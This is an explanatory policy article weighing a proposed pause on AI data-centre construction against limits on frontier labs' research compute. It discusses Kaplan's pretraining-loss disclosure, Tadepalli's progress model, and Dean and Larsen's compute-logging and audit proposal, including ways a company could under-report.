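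More compute hasn't given American developers a long lead in capability. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best public closed model when its weights came out in November. Warner's supporters can argue from this that the United States has no time to spare. Sanders's supporters can answer that if a fivefold advantage in compute yields a lead of only a few months, the country would lose little from a short pause.

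The bill quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as willing to slow down if other countries did too, but it contains no plan for negotiating with China. The export ban puts the most pressure on countries that can buy American chips freely, and China's purchases are already restricted.

A pause on construction would probably increase dependence on Chinese models. Chinese companies release many of the best open-weight models and would keep improving them. A hospital could use the new versions only if it could still find affordable chips to run them on.

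### Would it slow AI down?

Developers could still train new models on existing chips during a halt to construction. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips at New Carlisle could perform 10^26 operations in about three and a half days. Several American laws and bills use that amount of training compute to define a frontier model.

Frontier models may not need that much. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that developers adopt common limits based partly on that measure.

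According to Kaplan, better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss, but improvements in later stages of training raised their scores on Anthropic's capability index from 130 to 140.5.

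The word "most" allows for exceptions. On the forum LessWrong, a user argued in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the disclosure undermines agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's biggest models could still have used more than 10^26.

Kaplan's account weakens the case for pausing construction to slow AI, but doesn't eliminate it. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, making training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The final training run uses only part of their compute.

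Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a similar argument with a simple model:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In Tadepalli's model, progress depends on research compute and labour, including work done by AI. Doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. METR, an independent evaluator, had attributed 80% of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI's own contribution to research. Tadepalli puts that share below half once the extra research compute is counted, and concludes that the result supports rules restricting such compute. The model's exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

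A pause on construction would slow research somewhat, but a developer with a fixed number of chips could keep its research growing by shifting chips from customers to research. A construction pause without a limit on research could therefore reduce access and do little for safety.

### Limiting research instead of buildings

By contrast, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers use a smaller share of their compute to make models more capable and a larger share to serve customers. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while serving customers rises to 51%.

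Customers start with about 19% of the compute in the example, so they would get 2.7 times as much from the same chips. At the estimated growth rate, a similar increase would take almost ten months of new building worldwide. In Tadepalli's model, cutting research compute from 66 to 20 would slow progress by about 42% if labour stayed the same.

The proposal has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it took and which chips it used.
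2. It converts the hours to a common unit, estimates how much capacity was idle, and sorts the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Work that serves both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities research.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it says don't improve capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

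Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company could do research on outside chips that the log doesn't cover, or label capabilities research as something else. Executives could lie, or staff could hide work from them. Training on a model's answers to customers also blurs the line between serving people and research. With stronger audits, Dean and Larsen think the error could stay around 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%.

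Privacy makes the audit harder. The log would leave out transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company from keeping their data, and a hospital would want such a contract. An auditor would need another way to tell the hospital's requests from disguised research.

Developers have taken some steps in this direction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how the company divides its compute and gives a first snapshot. The company plans to let outside evaluators check the figures. On 30 November it also said, according to 机器之心, that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, which it could do without a halt to construction.

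Capping research at a fixed percentage of compute would stop restraining it if the company kept growing. Once a developer's total compute triples, 20% of the new total equals 60% of the old one, nearly the 66% that research used at the start. At OpenAI's fourfold growth in 2025, tripling would take about ten months. Holding research down for longer would require a limit in chip-hours, which could stay fixed while new data centres served customers.

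The extra capacity would also go to the developer's own customers by default. A hospital with a subscription might get higher usage limits, but a university that wants to train its own model would benefit only if the developer gave up some of its rented chips or had to offer them to others.
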